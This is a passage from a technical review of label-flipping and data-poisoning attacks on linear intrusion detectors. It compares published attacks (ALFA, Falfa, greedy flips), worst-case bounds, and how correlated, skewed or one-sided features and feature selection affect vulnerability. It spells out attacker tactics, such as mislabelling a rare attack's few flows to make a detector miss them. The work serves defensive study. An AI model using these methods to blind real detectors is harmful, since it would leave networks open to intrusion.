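| Average of all ten | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |

An attacker who chose which labels to flip needed, on average, about two-thirds as many flips as random flipping to do the same damage. That fell to less than half on the letter and acoustic datasets, but choosing the flips gave no advantage on dna. Flipping the records nearest the decision boundary did much less damage than flipping at random, so an analyst who mislabels only borderline flows does relatively little harm.

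ALFA hardly beats the furthest-first strategy because it starts with almost the same flips. In its first round, ALFA has no retrained SVM yet, so it ranks records only by how much a flip would raise their loss under the original SVM. With hinge loss, the records that the SVM classifies correctly by the widest margin rank highest, and furthest-first also favors these. ALFA's later rounds added little against linear SVMs.

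Chosen flips added much more damage against SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, than against linear SVMs. With 200 training records, ALFA had to flip 11% of labels on average to reduce the RBF SVMs to guessing at random, compared with 27% for random flips. This supports part of the case for tolerance, since the straight boundary was harder to ruin than the flexible one.

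Collecting more data, which helps against random noise, did not protect the linear SVM from ALFA. On acoustic, ALFA had to flip 17.1% of the labels to defeat the SVM with 100 training records and 17.4% with 300. On satimage, the share fell from 32.2% to 22.3%. The number of labels the attacker must flip does grow with the data set. If 17% also held for 100,000 flows, the attacker would need 17,000 flips, but results from 100 to 300 records are a weak basis for that extrapolation.

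An error rate of 50% is also an extreme target, because a detector becomes useless long before that. Xiao and colleagues, by then working with Biggio, instead measured the error at different shares of flipped labels. They used five data sets with 500 training records each, and chose C by cross-validation instead of fixing it at 1. The comparison included four attacks. Two were ALFA and a version of the 2011 attack that looks for the flips that turn the boundary most, and the other two were new. One new attack treats labels as continuous numbers and changes them step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss. The other, "correlated clusters", starts from single random flips, tries random additions, and keeps growing the sets that cause the most errors.

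With 20% of labels flipped, these four attacks brought the error close to 50%, while the random, nearest-first and furthest-first strategies hardly reached 30%. Those figures cover linear and RBF SVMs together, and Xiao and colleagues add that furthest-first did rather well against the linear ones. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall and also the slowest. It brought the error on dna to almost 50%, although against an RBF SVM. The data set had seemed resistant because ALFA did no better than chance on it against a linear SVM, but that may partly reflect a weak search by ALFA.

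### When there are few records for each weight

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) attacked a linear classifier with hinge loss more directly. They flip each remaining record's label in turn, retrain the classifier each time, and keep the flip that causes the highest loss on a separate validation set. They repeat this for each further flip. Choosing 20 flips among 100 records takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs, which is feasible only because the training set is so small.

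With 20% of labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on a spam data set. These multiples depend heavily on the original error, since six times 1% is still only 6%. Paudice and colleagues did not test random flips for comparison, because their main interest was a defence based on nearest neighbours. Their results therefore show that flipped labels can badly damage an undefended linear classifier, but not how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip.

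The digit experiment also lacked the large surplus of examples over weights that made linear rules look tolerant. Each image has 784 features and the training set had only 100 records, so the classifier could fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. An intrusion detector with 20 features and 100,000 flows has far more examples than weights, so it is much less able to fit wrong labels.

The same problem affects *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a 2026 comparison that trained models on 8,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%. Logistic regression needs 784 weights and an offset for each class, or 7,850 numbers, nearly one for every training image. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost only 0.75 percentage points.

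All the flips in that comparison were random, so it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing which labels to flip. It does count against the claim that linear rules are especially tolerant of flipped labels, at least when data are scarce. The exact losses are somewhat uncertain because they come from a single random seed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a linear SVM lost 5.2 points with 5% of labels flipped and 6.6 points with 10%, but only 6.0 points with 20%.

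*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) compares random and chosen flips on ten data sets arranged in rows and columns, as flow records are. With 10% of labels flipped, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.98 points on average. The paper's own attack, Falfa, lowered it by 7.6 points, with losses from 2.3 to 11.6, and ALFA lowered it by 7.4. Neither attack's figure applies directly to a linear detector, because Falfa targeted a neural network with two hidden layers and ALFA ran on an RBF SVM.

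Falfa works on any classifier that minimises cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. For logistic regression, Falfa starts by flipping random labels and retraining the classifier. It then compares each record's new score with its score from the classifier trained on clean labels, and flips the labels of the benign records whose scores have risen most and the attack records whose scores have fallen most. Each round moves the boundary further in the direction it has already shifted. Falfa settled after two rounds on average, and on its slowest data set it took 22 seconds, compared with 406 for ALFA.

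Chang and colleagues also found that chosen flips are harder to notice than random ones. As random flips increased, accuracy on the training labels and on clean test data fell at a similar rate, so an operator would see that the classifier fitted its training data poorly. Falfa and ALFA look for labels that the retrained classifier can fit, which keeps training accuracy high while test accuracy falls. On a data set that was already hard to classify, training accuracy even rose as the attacker flipped more labels. An operator who checks only training accuracy could mistake a successful attack for an easy classification problem.

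### How bad the worst case can be

All these attacks are heuristics, so a better attack could do more damage than their results show. Learning theory provides bounds that do not depend on a particular attack. Xiao and colleagues quote two such bounds for training data in which a share η is corrupt. The test error is at least η/(1 − η) under stochastic label noise and at least 2η under adversarial label noise, or 25% and 40% when η is 20%.

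The first bound cannot apply to random flips as defined here. In the example with four kinds of flow, least squares makes no errors when 20% of the labels are flipped at random, given enough data. The formula applies to a harsher model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993), where an adversary controls a random subset of the training examples and can replace each one completely, including its features.

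Suppose one kind of flow makes up a share p of the traffic. Genuine examples of it appear in the training data at a rate of (1 − η)p. The adversary turns every captured example into a flow of this kind with the opposite label, which adds fakes at a rate of η. When (1 − η)p = η, the two labels are equally common, so no learner can determine which is correct, and it may misclassify every flow of this kind. Solving for p gives the formula for their share of the traffic, η/(1 − η).

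The second bound comes from *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999). The paper's adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. It may also change features, but label flips alone are enough to reach the bound. Suppose the 40 attacks among the first section's 1,000 flows all have the same feature values. An attacker who flips 20 of their labels, or 2% of all labels, leaves 20 of these identical records labelled "attack" and 20 labelled "benign".

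The training set would be exactly the same if all 40 flows were benign and the attacker had relabelled 20 of them as attacks. Whatever a learner decides about these flows, it is wrong about all 40 in one of the two cases. That error covers only 4% of the traffic, or 2η, but if the flows are attacks, it means the detector misses every one of them.

Both bounds describe the worst data set for the defender, and the error can be lower on other data sets. If half the traffic consisted of identical attacks and the other half of identical benign flows, an attacker who flipped 10% of all labels would still leave most labels of each kind correct. A learner that followed the majority label for each kind would make no errors, although 2η is 20%.

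A learner that picks the linear rule with the fewest disagreements with the recorded labels also misclassifies at most 2η of its training records, provided some linear rule classifies them all correctly. After the attack, that perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the recorded labels, so the learner's rule disagrees with at most that share. It can be wrong about those records and about the share η whose labels were flipped. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. Squared, logistic and hinge loss don't have this guarantee, because one record far from the boundary can add more loss than many near it.

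### How much the attacker has to know

ALFA, Falfa and the greedy attack all assume the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the classifier. Paudice and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic but defend them as a way to measure the worst case. Xiao and colleagues left attacks with limited knowledge to future work. Results for these attacks therefore show what a well-informed insider could do. An outsider who has to guess the training data might pick flips that would damage a classifier trained on that guess but don't harm the real one.

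The usual reply is that a substitute model trained on similar traffic is good enough. This is plausible for linear rules because the attacker needs little information. The formula for least squares contains the features and label of each flipped record and the covariance matrix T, but not the victim's weights. An attacker with similar traffic could estimate T from that traffic. Against a linear SVM, furthest-first needs only a list of records in order of confidence. Two linear rules trained on different samples of the same traffic should rank largely the same attacks as most blatant. Furthest-first did about as well as ALFA in the 2012 experiments.

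None of these studies tested that reply, however. The substitute is likely to be least useful for the correlated-clusters and greedy attacks, because both retrain the actual victim on one candidate set after another and can exploit the peculiarities of a few hundred records. The substitute also fails if the attacker's traffic differs much from the victim's.

Full access to the labels is harder to replace than full knowledge. In all the experiments with chosen flips, the attacker could change any label, and every flip was weighted equally. A participant in federated learning controls only its own records, and a customer can dismiss only the alarms on its own network. If the most damaging records lie elsewhere, the attacker cannot flip their labels, even with a perfect substitute for full knowledge. The 2012 formulation could represent this restriction by giving a prohibitive weight to every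 label out of reach, but Xiao and colleagues never varied the weights.

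## The view that the data decide, and the part played by correlated and asymmetric features

In the 2012 experiments on linear SVMs, the ALFA attack had to flip 17% of the labels in one data set and 44% in another before the classifier did no better than chance. The attack, the classifier and the number of training records were the same, so the difference came from the data. The third view holds that this difference matters more than any general verdict on linear rules. If that is right, the operator of a detector needs to know which properties make data vulnerable to label flips, and whether network traffic has them.

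### One attack budget, seven data sets

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression. The attacker left the existing labels unchanged and added new points equal to 3% of the training set, with any features and labels within fixed limits. The table shows the SVM results for the best attack on each data set.

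| Data set | Task | Error before (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | handwritten digits | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | handwritten digits | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | income from census data | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | handwritten digits | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
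| Enron | spam email | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | spam email | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On any one data set, the four attacks usually did about equally well. Logistic regression gave almost the same ranking, with rises from 1.8 to 33.1 points. The Dogfish figure is the least certain, because Suya and colleagues also describe that rise as about 9 points and because the attack overfitted to the test images. It raised the error on them to 31.8%, but the error on clean training images to only 6.5%.

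Low error on clean data did not predict resistance to poisoning. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary, which cut the clean error to almost zero but left the data just as easy to poison. The Adult classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time before poisoning, yet the attacks raised its error only slightly.

### Separation, spread and room

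Suya and colleagues explain these differences with three quantities, all measured on the scores w·x that the clean rule gives:

- separation, the gap between the average scores of the two classes
- spread, the standard deviation of the scores within the classes
- room, the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poisoned point can have

Doubling the weights doubles the separation between the average scores of attacks and benign flows, the spread of the scores, and the width of the permitted range, so only the ratios of these quantities can be compared across data sets. For example, if attacks average a score of 1 and benign flows average −1, the separation is 2. If the spread is 0.5 and permitted scores run from −20 to 20, the separation is four times the spread but only a twentieth of the width of the permitted range.

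A single feature that follows a bell curve in each class shows most clearly why the first two quantities matter. If the class averages lie four standard deviations apart and the boundary is halfway between them, the rule misclassifies 2.3% of records. An attack that moves the boundary by one standard deviation raises the error to 8.0%. If the averages are only two standard deviations apart, the same move raises the error from 15.9% to 26.1%, a larger increase because more records lie near the boundary. Suya and colleagues proved that the best attack in this setting puts its points at the two ends of the permitted range, each with the wrong label. If the range is wide enough and the attacker can add enough points, this can reverse the sign of the weight, and the rule then misclassifies nearly every record.

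Room also appears in a bound that holds for any number of features. The poisoned rule has the lowest possible loss on the poisoned training data, so its loss there cannot exceed the loss of the clean rule on the same data. For hinge loss this gives

error after poisoning ≤ L + ε(1 + room),

where L is the clean rule's average loss on clean data and ε is the number of added points relative to the clean data. With L = 0.05, ε = 3% and a room of 5, the error is at most 23%. With a room of 40, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A tighter version gave 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached errors of 3.6% and 8.7%. A better attack might therefore do far more damage, even on the data sets that look robust.

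Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1–7 to vary these quantities. Letting the poisoned points have pixel values up to 10 times the legal maximum raised the damage from 2.4 to 15.6 points, while separation and spread stayed the same. Replacing the clearest digits with copies of those near the boundary raised the damage from 2.4 to 8.1 points. This second change reduced separation relative to both spread and room, so it does not show the effect of either ratio alone.

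The explanation fits Adult less well than the table suggests. Its ratios cover only the test records that the clean rule classified correctly. Over all test records, Adult's separation is 1.45 times its spread, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult resisted the attacks and Enron did not. Suya and colleagues argue for using only the correctly classified records when measuring how many new errors an attack causes. They describe their overall finding as a correlation and leave the causes open. The seven data sets include three pairs of digits and two versions of the same emails, so even the correlation rests on few independent cases.

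### From added points to flipped labels

An attacker who adds points can combine the largest permitted value of one feature with the smallest of another, but one who flips labels must use existing records. On Enron, the permitted scores covered a range about 100 times the gap between the classes, and few real emails are likely to lie near the ends of that range. But flipping a label also removes a correct one, which adding a point does not.

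The argument behind the bound still works for flips. Suppose an attacker flips a share η of the labels, training uses hinge loss without a penalty on large weights, and no flipped record had a score beyond ±M under the clean rule. Each flip raises the clean rule's loss on that record by at most 1 + M. The retrained rule has a total loss no higher than that, and every mistake on an unflipped record costs it at least 1. It may also be wrong about all the flipped records. Its error on the true training labels is therefore at most

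L + η(1 + M) + η = L + η(2 + M).

With L = 0.05, η = 3% and M = 4, this comes to 23%. Separation and spread still matter because they determine L. The highest scores among real records now matter instead of the room, so a detector trained on flows with moderate scores has some protection, while one trained on a few enormous flows may have none.

### Correlated features move the weights

Packet count and byte count rise and fall together, as do many features of a flow. To see what this does under least squares, add up the earlier formula for one flip over a set F of flipped records. The weights change by Δw = T⁻¹δ, where

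δ = −(2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the records in F,

is the push that the flips give to c, the covariances between features and label.

Let x₁ be the packet count and x₂ the byte count, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The eigenvalues of T are then the variances of the data along two perpendicular directions. The variance is 1.95 along the strong direction, (1, 1), in which both counts rise together, and 0.05 along the weak direction, (1, −1), in which packets rise while bytes fall. Multiplying by T⁻¹ divides a push along either direction by the variance in that direction, so a push of length 0.01 moves the weights by about 0.005 along the strong direction and by 0.2 along the weak one, which is 39 times as far.

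However, an attacker cannot push equally hard in both directions, because few flows have many packets and few bytes. A typical record lies only √0.05 = 0.22 from the average along the weak direction, compared with √1.95 = 1.40 along the strong one. Flipping its label therefore pushes 6.2 times less hard along the weak direction. Equal pushes would move the weights 39 times as far along the weak direction as along the strong one, but with this weaker push they move only 6.2 times as far.

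A mix of four equally common kinds of flow has exactly this T. Large attacks lie at (1.40, 1.40), small-packet attacks at (0.22, −0.22), and the two kinds of benign flow at the opposite points, (−1.40, −1.40) and (−0.22, 0.22).

| Flipped labels | Weights | Distance moved | Score of large attacks | Score of small-packet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.59, −1.88) | – | 1 | 1 |
| 20% of flows at ±(1.40, 1.40) | (2.45, −2.02) | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1 |
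| 20% of flows at ±(0.22, −0.22) | (1.70, −0.98) | 1.26 | 1 | 0.6 |

Flips along the weak direction cut the weight on byte count almost in half, yet they lower the affected scores by 0.4, exactly as much as flips along the strong direction do. The weights move a lot in the weak direction, but the records vary very little in it, so the two effects cancel.

This cancellation happens under any invertible linear change of features. Replacing the features x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, changes T to ATAᵀ, c to Ac and the weights to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so the score of every flow is still w·x, whichever labels an attacker has flipped. For example, an engineer could replace packet and byte counts with their sum and difference, rescale both, and get uncorrelated features that give every flow the same score as before. Correlation alone therefore makes the weights of unpenalised least squares unstable,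 but not its predictions. The instability still matters to an analyst who reads the weights to find out why an alarm went off.

Leverage measures how strongly a record can pull predictions, and it does not depend on this choice of features. For record i it equals

hᵢ = (1 + xᵢᵀT⁻¹xᵢ)/n,

and flipping the record's label moves its own score by 2hᵢ towards the wrong side. The average leverage is the number of weights, counting the offset, divided by the number of records. For 20 features and 100,000 flows, that is 0.00021, so a flip on an average flow hardly moves even that flow's own score.

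### When the predictions suffer too

Ridge regression breaks the cancellation because it penalises squared weights, which replaces T with T + λI. With λ = 0.1, the two eigenvalues become 2.05 and 0.15, and an equal push moves the weights 14 times as far along the weak direction as along the strong one, down from 39 times. In the last row of the table, the movement falls from 1.26 to 0.42.

The ridge penalty also shrinks what the rule learned from correct labels. Small-packet attacks now score 0.33 with clean labels and 0.2 after the flips, so the flips still remove 40% of the score. The attacker still has to flip half of those flows' labels to bring the score to zero. Ridge mainly protects flows that the rule classifies along the strong direction, because a disturbance along the weak direction now adds less to their scores.

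The units of measurement also matter once the weights are penalized. A byte count recorded in megabytes instead of kilobytes needs a weight 1,000 times as large to have the same effect, so a penalty that was mild before can nearly remove the feature. Scaling features to equal standard deviations avoids this dependence on units, but it is also a choice about which directions the penalty shrinks.

How much a penalty helps depends on who sets its strength, and when. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that earlier work exaggerated the damage by fixing the strength before the attack. They instead re-tuned it on a small set of trusted records. The tuned strength rose as the attacker added more points, and it reduced the damage without lowering accuracy when there was no attack. A fixed penalty either lowered accuracy on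 clean data or was too weak to keep the classifier from being vulnerable. These experiments used images, logistic regression and neural networks, and the attacker could choose features as well as labels. Suya and colleagues, who fixed the strength for each data set, found that their conclusions hardly depended on it. An operator would also need trusted labels for the tuning.

*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) links this protection to stability and quotes a definition of a stable algorithm as one whose output barely changes when one training record changes. When features are correlated, whether unpenalised least squares meets this definition can depend on whether "output" means its weights or its scores, because the weights can be unstable while the scores are stable.

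Small training sets also make the scores unstable, as in the earlier digit experiment, which had more features than records. The average leverage reaches 1 once there are as many independent weights as records. A near-copy of an existing feature makes this worse because it adds another weight to fit but little new information.

Traffic that changes after training is probably the greater danger for a large network. Suppose a new application produces flows one unit out along the weak direction, 4.5 times the usual distance. After the flips in the last row of the table, the scores of these flows are off by 1.26, compared with 0.28 for a typical training flow. After the flips along the strong direction, flows one unit out in that direction would have scores off by only 0.20. A test on more traffic from the original network would show no difference between the two attacks.

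Network data do shift in this way, at least between public data sets. *Feature Relevance is Contextual* (Martins, Goldschmidt and Salles, 2026) compared how informative the same features were about matching kinds of attack in three data sets. On an index where 1 means equal relevance in all three, the size of the largest packet scored 0.94, but flow duration scored only 0.35 and the size of the smallest packet 0.37. These figures describe single features, not the correlations between them, and part of the difference may come from how researchers staged the attacks.

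### Long tails and leverage

A traffic feature can be asymmetric in two ways. A skewed feature has a long tail on one side, as byte counts do when most flows are small and a few are very large. A one-sided feature is informative about only one class or one kind of attack. Both can give a few records high leverage, but the remedies differ.

In a detector with one skewed feature, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and n = 10,000 training records, the slope equals c. Flipping k records of the same class at a distance of z standard deviations changes the slope by 2kz/n, so ten flips change it by 0.002 at z = 1 and by 0.04 at z = 20. If the clean slope was 0.1, the ten flips at z = 20 remove 40% of it by changing 0.1% of the labels, while ten random flips would remove about 0.2%.

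Ten records 20 standard deviations from the mean contribute 10 × 20²/10,000 = 0.4 to the variance, or 40% of the total. Each has a leverage of about 0.04, compared with an average of 0.0002. An attacker could find them by sorting the flows by size, without knowing the classifier.

Taking logarithms and clipping, two common ways of preparing data, both reduce this leverage. Suppose the feature is a byte count with an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 50,000. The ten flows, at about a million bytes each, are then about 20 standard deviations above the average. If the base-10 logarithms of all the counts average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, these flows have a logarithm of about 6 and are only 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Clipping replaces every value above a cap with the cap. If the cap is five standard deviations above the average and no other flows exceed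 it, clipping also shrinks the standard deviation to 0.79 of its old value, so the ten flows end up 6.3 new standard deviations above the average.

| Byte count | Position of the ten flows | Change in slope from ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 20 | 0.040 |
| Clipped at 5 standard deviations | 6.3 | 0.013 |
| Logarithm | 3.4 | 0.007 |

Neither step is an invertible linear change of features, so both change the predictions. Clipping makes a flow of 300,000 bytes look the same as one of a million, which could hide the theft of a large database. Taking logarithms keeps the order of the flows but reduces the difference between large and very large ones. Either step may improve or harm detection on clean data, so an engineer has to test that separately.

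The steps should help with the other losses too. Under hinge or logistic loss, a single record's pull on the weights is at most its feature vector divided by n, so a record with huge values can still outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) counted keywords in PDF files to detect malicious ones, and capped every count at 20. The cap limited the attacker without reducing accuracy on clean data. Without it, they note, an attacker could add unlimited keywords to a file and influence training at will. An attacker who can both send traffic and flip labels could similarly create very long flows and then have them mislabelled.

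### Features that reveal only one attack

A one-sided feature creates a weakness that clipping cannot remove. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training flows belong to a rare attack, and a yes-or-no feature z equals 1 for those flows and 0 for all others. After an unpenalised least-squares fit, the errors ỹ − s, where ỹ is the recorded label and s the score, sum to zero over the 20 flows, because otherwise changing the weight on z would reduce the loss. The average score of these flows therefore equals their average recorded label.

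With correct labels, the average is 1. If an attacker relabels 11 of the 20 flows as benign, it falls to (9 − 11)/20 = −0.1. If the 20 flows are alike in their other features, the detector then misses all of them, although the attacker has changed only 0.11% of the labels. Other suspicious features do not help, because training gives z a negative weight that cancels them. Flipping 20% of all labels at random would mislabel about four of the 20 flows and leave their average score at 0.6.

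The value z = 1 lies 22 standard deviations from the mean of z, so this feature is heavily skewed as well as one-sided. Each of the 20 flows has a leverage of at least 1/20. Capping z below 1 only rescales it. If z were uncorrelated with the other features, a ridge penalty of 0.1 on the unscaled feature would shrink its weight to about 2% of the clean value, so the detector would hardly use it even without an attack. If the engineer first scales z to a standard deviation of 1, the weight keeps 91% of its value, and the penalty barely limits the attack.

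Real intrusion data contain features of this kind, though rarely such pure ones. Martins and colleagues scored each feature's relevance to each class, with the scores for a class adding up to 1. In one collection, the number of packets between 128 and 256 bytes was the most relevant feature for password guessing over SSH, a protocol for remote login, with a score of 0.2253. The same feature's score rounded to zero for a slow attack on web servers. Retransmitted packets were the main sign of another slow attack, Slowloris. The study shows only that individual attacks can depend on specialised features, since it did not involve flipped labels or linear detectors.

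*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studied attacks on one group of records at a time. The attacks added points to the training data of a linear SVM until it misclassified at least half of the chosen group. When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, some groups took many more added points than others. The best predictor of the number needed was how much higher the loss on clean data was for a model that misclassified the group than for the model trained on clean data. The smaller this difference, the fewer points the attacker needed.

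The rare attack above is an extreme case. A rule that gives all 20 flows a score of −1 can agree with the clean rule everywhere else, because only the weight on z needs to change. If the flows scored 1 before, the squared loss on each rises from 0 to 4, but the average over the training set rises by only 0.008. Rose and colleagues added points with chosen features, but they report that earlier experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, which relied mostly on random label flips, also found large differences. Among ten groups in the Adult data, the loss of accuracy varied by as much as 44%.

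Separation and spread cannot show which groups are at risk, since both are averages over whole classes in which 20 flows barely count.

### Poisoning the choice of features

Engineers often discard most features before or during training to save time and avoid fitting noise. Correlation matters more when they do this, because many methods choose features by the size of their weights, and flipped labels can easily change the weights of correlated features even when the scores barely change. LASSO, for example, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

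Suppose packet and byte counts again have a correlation of 0.95, and their covariances with the label are c = (0.50, 0.49). With a LASSO penalty of 0.4 and the usual halved squared loss, the best weights are (0.1, 0), so the rule keeps packets and drops bytes. If flips change c to (0.49, 0.50), the best weights become (0, 0.1). The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the attacker flips records where this difference is two standard deviations from its mean, in the direction that favours bytes, the switch requires flipping about 1.6% of the labels. The old and new scores still have a correlation of 0.95, so most verdicts stay the same even though the rule now uses a different feature. The scores differ on flows where the two counts diverge, such as a flood of tiny packets.

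The PDF experiment by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues shows that an attack can damage both feature selection and classification. They trained LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties, on 300 files described by 114 keyword counts. The attacker added files with carefully chosen counts. When these made up 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rose from 2% to about 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. Adding copies of randomly picked existing files with flipped labels did much less harm. This comparison is the closest to label flipping, and it supports the earlier finding that the choice of records matters.

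The selection broke down long before the error peaked. To measure this, the researchers compared the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using Kuncheva's index:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the number of features and r is the number that appear in both lists. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for lists that agree only by chance. With d = 114 and k = 30, chance alone gives an overlap of about 8. Added files making up less than 5% of the training data brought LASSO's index close to 0, so its choice of keywords was almost random relative to the original one. Ridge held up better, probably because it spreads its weight over many features and no single file can change the ranking much.

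The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a separate sample of 300 similar files. This is some evidence that a substitute data set is good enough, which the experiments on chosen flips did not test. In this attack, however, the attacker could also design the features.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that this experiment kept the penalty strength constant as the attack grew, which made the methods look weaker than they need to be. When they tuned the strength on trusted data, both the squared and the absolute penalty had a stabilising effect. Their result weakens the case against LASSO as a method, but it does not help a team that tunes its penalty on the same poisoned labels.

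Selection can also remove the one-sided features by accident. Martins and colleagues found that averaging relevance over all traffic dilutes the signals of rare attacks, so a method that ranks features once for the whole data set may drop the only sign of an attack. The detector then cannot detect that attack, even if no labels have been flipped. If the feature carrying the signal ranks barely high enough to be selected, flipping the labels on a few of the rare attack's records could be enough to exclude it.

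### How much intrusion data has to add

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim about network traffic, concluding that "anisotropic or asymmetric features" act as catalysts for poisoning. They randomly flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels in four security datasets and trained six kinds of classifier, including an SVM and a perceptron, another linear classifier. The SVM's performance levelled off once 15% of labels were wrong on the two datasets they judged more regular, BotDroid and CTU-13, but kept fluctuating on UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017.

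The evidence for a link with the features is weak. Paracha and colleagues judged the shape of each data set from plots of a few principal components, and they never changed that shape while keeping the rest of the data the same. The four sets also differ in their attacks, features and size, from 1,367 records in BotDroid to 692,703 in CIC-IDS-2017. "Anisotropic" describes a cloud of points that is longer in one direction than another, and correlation produces this shape. For unpenalised least squares, a linear change of features would remove that property without changing any predictions. This argument does not extend to skew, and the study does not separate the effects of skew and correlation.

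Some of the paper's results are evidence against the claim. The attack success rate for the SVM is higher on the regular BotDroid data than on the irregular UNSW-NB15 data at every level of flipping (0.20 against 0.034 at 5%, and 0.33 against 0.15 at 25%). These rates may be wrong, however, because they are identical to those for naive Bayes, a quite different classifier, on all four data sets, and several are negative, which is impossible for a share of poisoned records, as the paper defines the rate. The best support for the claim is that flipping labels changed which principal component had the most weight in the SVM only on UNSW-NB15, where the original top component's weight fell from 0.81 to 0.30 with 15% of labels flipped.

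Researchers could easily run a better test by training one linear detector on the same flows with raw, clipped and logarithmic byte counts, flipping the same labels each time, and comparing the damage. They could also add near-copies of a feature, with and without a penalty, to isolate the effect of correlation. None of the studies above did this on network traffic, so the case that skewed and one-sided features make intrusion detectors fragile rests mainly on the algebra and on experiments with digits, emails and PDF files.

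## How flipped labels change true and false positive rates and the ROC curve

Most of the experiments so far measured damage as a rise in the overall error rate, but the operator of an intrusion detector needs to know the true and false positive rates separately. Flipped labels can change these rates by reordering the scores, so that attacks no longer rank above benign flows, or by shifting the alarm threshold while leaving the ranking intact. An operator can correct a misplaced threshold in minutes, but a bad ranking lasts until someone retrains the detector on better labels.

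### Random flips move the threshold

Let η be the probability that a flow with given features is an attack, and η̃ the probability that its recorded label is "attack". Under class-conditional noise with flip rates ρ₊ for attacks and ρ₋ for benign flows,

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋.

As before, the flows keep their order if ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1. A detector that learns η̃ from the recorded labels usually raises an alarm when η̃ exceeds 1/2. Solving that condition for η gives

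η > (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The right-hand side is still 1/2 when the flip rates are equal, but unequal rates make the detector's threshold stricter or looser than the operator intended.

Suppose 10,000 training flows include 1,000 attacks, and the detector uses one feature, x, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign flows and 2 for attacks. A value x is then e^(2x−2) times as common among attacks as among benign flows. Since there are nine benign flows for each attack, the odds that a flow is an attack are e^(2x−2)/9. These odds reach 1 at x = 2.10, which is the threshold with clean labels. If 300 randomly chosen attacks are labelled "benign", ρ₊ is 0.3, and an alarm requires η to exceed 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. The odds must then exceed 2.5, which moves the threshold to x = 2.56.

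| Relabelled at random | Threshold on x | TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 461 | 161 | 93.0% |
| 450 benign flows | 2.05 | 48% | 2.0% | 482 | 183 | 93.0% |
| 300 attacks | 2.56 | 29% | 0.5% | 289 | 48 | 92.4% |
| 400 attacks | 2.90 | 18% | 0.2% | 183 | 17 | 91.7% |
| 500 attacks | none | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row. Relabelling attacks has a much larger effect than relabelling benign flows because attacks are scarce. 300 labels are 30% of the attacks, while 450 are 5% of the benign flows. Once half of the attacks are mislabelled, which takes 5% of all labels, η̃ never exceeds 1/2 and the detector flags nothing, although it still ranks flows as well as before.

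With 300 attacks relabelled, the detector misses 172 more attacks but raises 114 fewer false alarms, so accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

An operator who knows the flip rates can undo the shift. Setting η to 1/2 in the first formula gives the correct threshold on η̃, (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.35 with 300 attacks relabelled. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, credit this rule to Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, and show how to estimate the rates from the noisy data. If some flows are certainly attacks and others certainly benign, η̃ ranges from ρ₋ to 1 − ρ₊, so the lowest estimated probability gives ρ₋ and the highest gives 1 − ρ₊. In the example, η̃ never exceeds 0.7, so ρ₊ = 0.3.

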